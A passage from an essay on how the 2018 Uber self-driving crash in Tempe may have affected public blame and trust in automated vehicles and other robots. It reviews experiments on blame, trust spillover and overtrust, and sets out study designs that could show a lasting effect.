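In *When Both Human and Machine Drivers Make Mistakes*, Zhai and colleagues (2023) analysed public comments about the Uber case and then gave participants written versions of a similar crash. People held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, though they still held the manufacturer partly responsible. When the person in the seat was an ordinary driver, participants split responsibility equally between driver and manufacturer. The difference makes sense, because a test driver is paid to watch. Whether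 the driver had drifted off out of boredom or had chosen a distraction made no significant difference. If Vasquez had gone to trial, her lawyers' comparison of her with other people who monitor machines might not have done much to persuade the jury, though jurors would have heard expert witnesses, whereas the participants read only a paragraph or two.

*Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared the blame people assigned to a self-driving car and to a human driver for a mistake in the same situation. Participants blamed both less when the situation was harder, but they consistently blamed the automated car more. This result is compatible with the earlier one. People judge a machine on its own more harshly than a person, but when a careless person is also involved, much of the blame shifts to that person, roughly as Elish's moral crumple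 zone would predict.

The worry about juries has little support so far. In *Benavides*, the Florida Autopilot case, jurors gave the distracted driver 67 per cent of the fault, which matches the experiments, but they also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors can blame the driver more and still punish the manufacturer heavily, because they do not have to choose one defendant, as the public in effect did when it blamed Vasquez.

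The best evidence on robots other than cars is an experiment that Furlough, Stokes and Gillan published in 2021. Participants read about human-robot teams that had failed at a task, then divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. They usually blamed the human most. They blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as the human, but one described as non-autonomous hardly more than the surroundings. If the same is true of pavement robots, a company that advertises its robot's autonomy will find it harder to blame a remote supervisor after an accident.

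### Whether one machine's failure lowers trust in others

The Tempe crash could have hurt companies unconnected to Uber through trust spillover, in which one machine's behaviour changes people's trust in another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested a similar effect in *Algorithmic Transference*, with 13 preregistered studies and 3,724 participants. In one scenario, people read that an algorithm in one American state had made a mistake in allocating disability benefits, then judged how likely an algorithm in another state was to err. Other participants read the same story about a human official.

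People generalised the algorithm's failure more widely than the official's. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike, whereas people know that officials vary. They measured the effect as a difference in questionnaire ratings minutes after the story, so its size is weak evidence of how a car buyer or a city council would behave a year later.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), studied moral judgement instead of competence. In their first study, 720 people read about harmful behaviour by either a chatbot or a human assistant. Participants thought worse of the offender and of its whole group, and the spillover was about the same size for chatbots and humans. In the second study, 684 people read about a named offender described only as an AI or a human. Participants thought worse of AIs in general but not of humans in general,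 so only this study found the double standard in the title.

Neither project used a physical robot or involved bodily injury. Soh and colleagues (2020) used one in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. Their participants watched a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, succeed or fail at household tasks, or rode in a self-driving car in virtual reality, and then rated their trust in the same machine for other tasks. Trust carried over more between tasks that seemed similar. The study measured spillover within one machine, but it hints that spillover between machines may also depend on how similar their tasks are. A car and a delivery robot both have to spot pedestrians, so a car's failure to do so may well affect opinion of the robot. It would probably affect opinion of a robot vacuum cleaner less.

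AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with driverless robotaxis and private cars declined over those six years, while comfort with driverless trains and subways increased. This also suggests that people do not judge all automated vehicles alike.

Within days of the Tempe crash, Toyota paused its tests on American public roads, saying that the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally, and the city of Boston asked the developer nuTonomy to suspend its trials there. The New York Times reported at the end of 2018 that people in the neighbouring city of Chandler had thrown rocks at Waymo's test cars and slashed a tyre. One man who pointed a gun at a Waymo car told police that he hated driverless cars and referred to the Tempe death. But some of the attacks in Chandler predated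 the crash, so it did not start the hostility.

Spillover can also be reasonable. If two companies share software, a supplier or a regulator, a failure at one is evidence about the other. Someone who learned that other developers could still test in Arizona as ATG had, for example, had good reason to doubt the state's oversight and become warier of every test car there. The Tempe crash was not a sound reason to distrust a driverless train on a fenced track.

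### Delivery robots, drones and humanoid robots

Survey evidence on other robots is much thinner. In AAA's January 2019 survey, 44 per cent of drivers were comfortable with fully self-driving vehicles delivering food or packages, 53 per cent with low-speed people movers at airports and theme parks, and only 19 per cent with self-driving cars carrying their children or loved ones. Drivers were more comfortable with low speeds and with carrying goods rather than family, which ought to favour delivery robots. However, AAA asked about delivery by full-size vehicles, and about using a service rather than encountering a robot as a pedestrian.

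Abrams and colleagues (2021) proposed a separate measure of whether pedestrians accept the robots' presence at all, which they call existence acceptance. The usual questionnaires measure whether people find a product useful and easy to operate, and these criteria don't apply to a wheelchair user whose path a robot has blocked. Toronto's ban and the Chicago petition were objections to the robots' presence, which a survey of satisfied customers would not have predicted.

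People have often objected to drones because of privacy and noise. Pew found in 2017 that 54 per cent of Americans thought drones should not be allowed to fly near people's homes. That poll predates the crash, and opinions about drones are poor evidence of the crash's effects because drones are a different technology and raise different worries.

Europe has the longest run of comparable figures on attitudes to robots in general. *Are Robots Becoming Unpopular?* (Gnambs and Appel, 2019) analysed representative surveys of more than 80,000 people in 27 EU countries between 2012 and 2017 and found that attitudes had become more negative, especially to robots at work. Because this decline was under way before Herzberg died, a comparison of 2017 with 2019 that ignored the earlier trend would wrongly attribute some of the decline to the Tempe crash.

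No published study appears to have measured public opinion of delivery robots, drones or humanoids before and after a known accident, whether the Tempe crash or one involving those robots. There is hardly a baseline for humanoids, because few people have seen one in person. The spillover experiments make it plausible that the Tempe crash damaged trust in other robots, but this is so far untested.

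### Too much trust

Vasquez's trust in the car contributed to Herzberg's death, though the crash is usually described as a blow to trust. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust should match what a machine can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on a machine in situations it can't handle, and too little leads them to give up one that would have served them well. By that standard, higher trust is an improvement only if the machine is capable enough to justify it.

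*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed how strongly people can overtrust a robot. Each of 26 participants followed a robot through a building to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot guided badly, for instance by going to the wrong room first. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back, although participants could have left by the door they had entered. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier. In small follow-up trials, the robot directed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come.

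The participants were in a university building and may have assumed that no experimenter would let them come to harm, which would make their trust in the robot look greater than it was. But in the same group's earlier tests in a computer simulation, people did stop following a robot after it failed. People behaved differently in front of a real robot with an alarm ringing, which is a reason to doubt any survey or written-scenario experiment that claims to forecast how people will act around robots.

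Salem and colleagues (2015) also found a difference between what people said about a robot and how they acted. In a house at the University of Hertfordshire, 40 people spent time with a home robot that worked properly for some and made obvious errors for others. Those who saw the errors rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely as the others to carry out its strange requests, such as pouring orange juice into a pot plant.

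Pedestrians can also trust self-driving cars too much. Roughly one in five of the adults Batur and Pendyala surveyed said they would step out in front of a self-driving car more readily than in front of a car driven by a person, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to say so. This confidence has some basis with Waymo's cars. Researchers from the company and its partners reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same kind of roads. The same confidence could have been fatal with ATG's car in 2018, whose software predicted that pedestrians would cross only near crosswalks.

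Whether the public's fear is justified depends on which machines people are afraid of, and most surveys don't distinguish between them. "A self-driving vehicle" could mean a Waymo in Phoenix or a start-up's first prototype. Fear of Uber's test cars was warranted in March 2018, but for reasons the public didn't know, including the 18 drivers caught with phones. A person who fears every driverless car equally in 2026 is ignoring how much the cars' records have differed over the past eight years.

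### Evidence that would show a lasting effect

A lasting effect would mean people trust self-driving cars less today than they would have if Herzberg had lived. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a convincing study would need several things that existing surveys lack.

To detect a lasting change in public trust after the crash, surveys would have to use the same question and method from before March 2018 until years afterwards. They would also need larger samples. If about two-thirds of people are afraid, two surveys of 1,000 people each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 6 points. A lasting change of 3 points is a more realistic guess after several years, and each survey would need about 4,000 people to have the same chance of detecting it.

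Daily polling interviews would help separate the effects of the Tempe and Tesla crashes on public fear. Tesla's statement that Autopilot had been on came 12 days after Herzberg's death, so a jump in fear in between would point to the Uber crash as the cause. A polling company that ran a daily tracker on technology that spring might still have usable data.

Researchers would also need a comparison group that the news hardly reached, or at least a record of who had heard of the crash. If fear rose mainly among those who had heard of it and stayed higher among them, that would be fairly strong evidence that the crash caused the increase, though not conclusive, because people who follow technology news differ from those who don't.

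People's behaviour would be the strongest evidence of how the crash affected trust. In December 2018, less than nine months after the crash, Waymo began charging passengers for rides in an area around Phoenix that included Tempe. Its records could show whether people who lived near the crash site on Mill Avenue were slower to sign up than people of similar age and income in other suburbs, but Waymo has not published such a comparison.

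The same design would work for delivery robots and would cost less. A researcher could have counted how often customers in Tallinn ordered from Starship before and after the bus collision there in October 2026, and compared the change with that in another Estonian town where Starship's robots run. A survey of pedestrians in both places, repeated a year later, would include people who never order.
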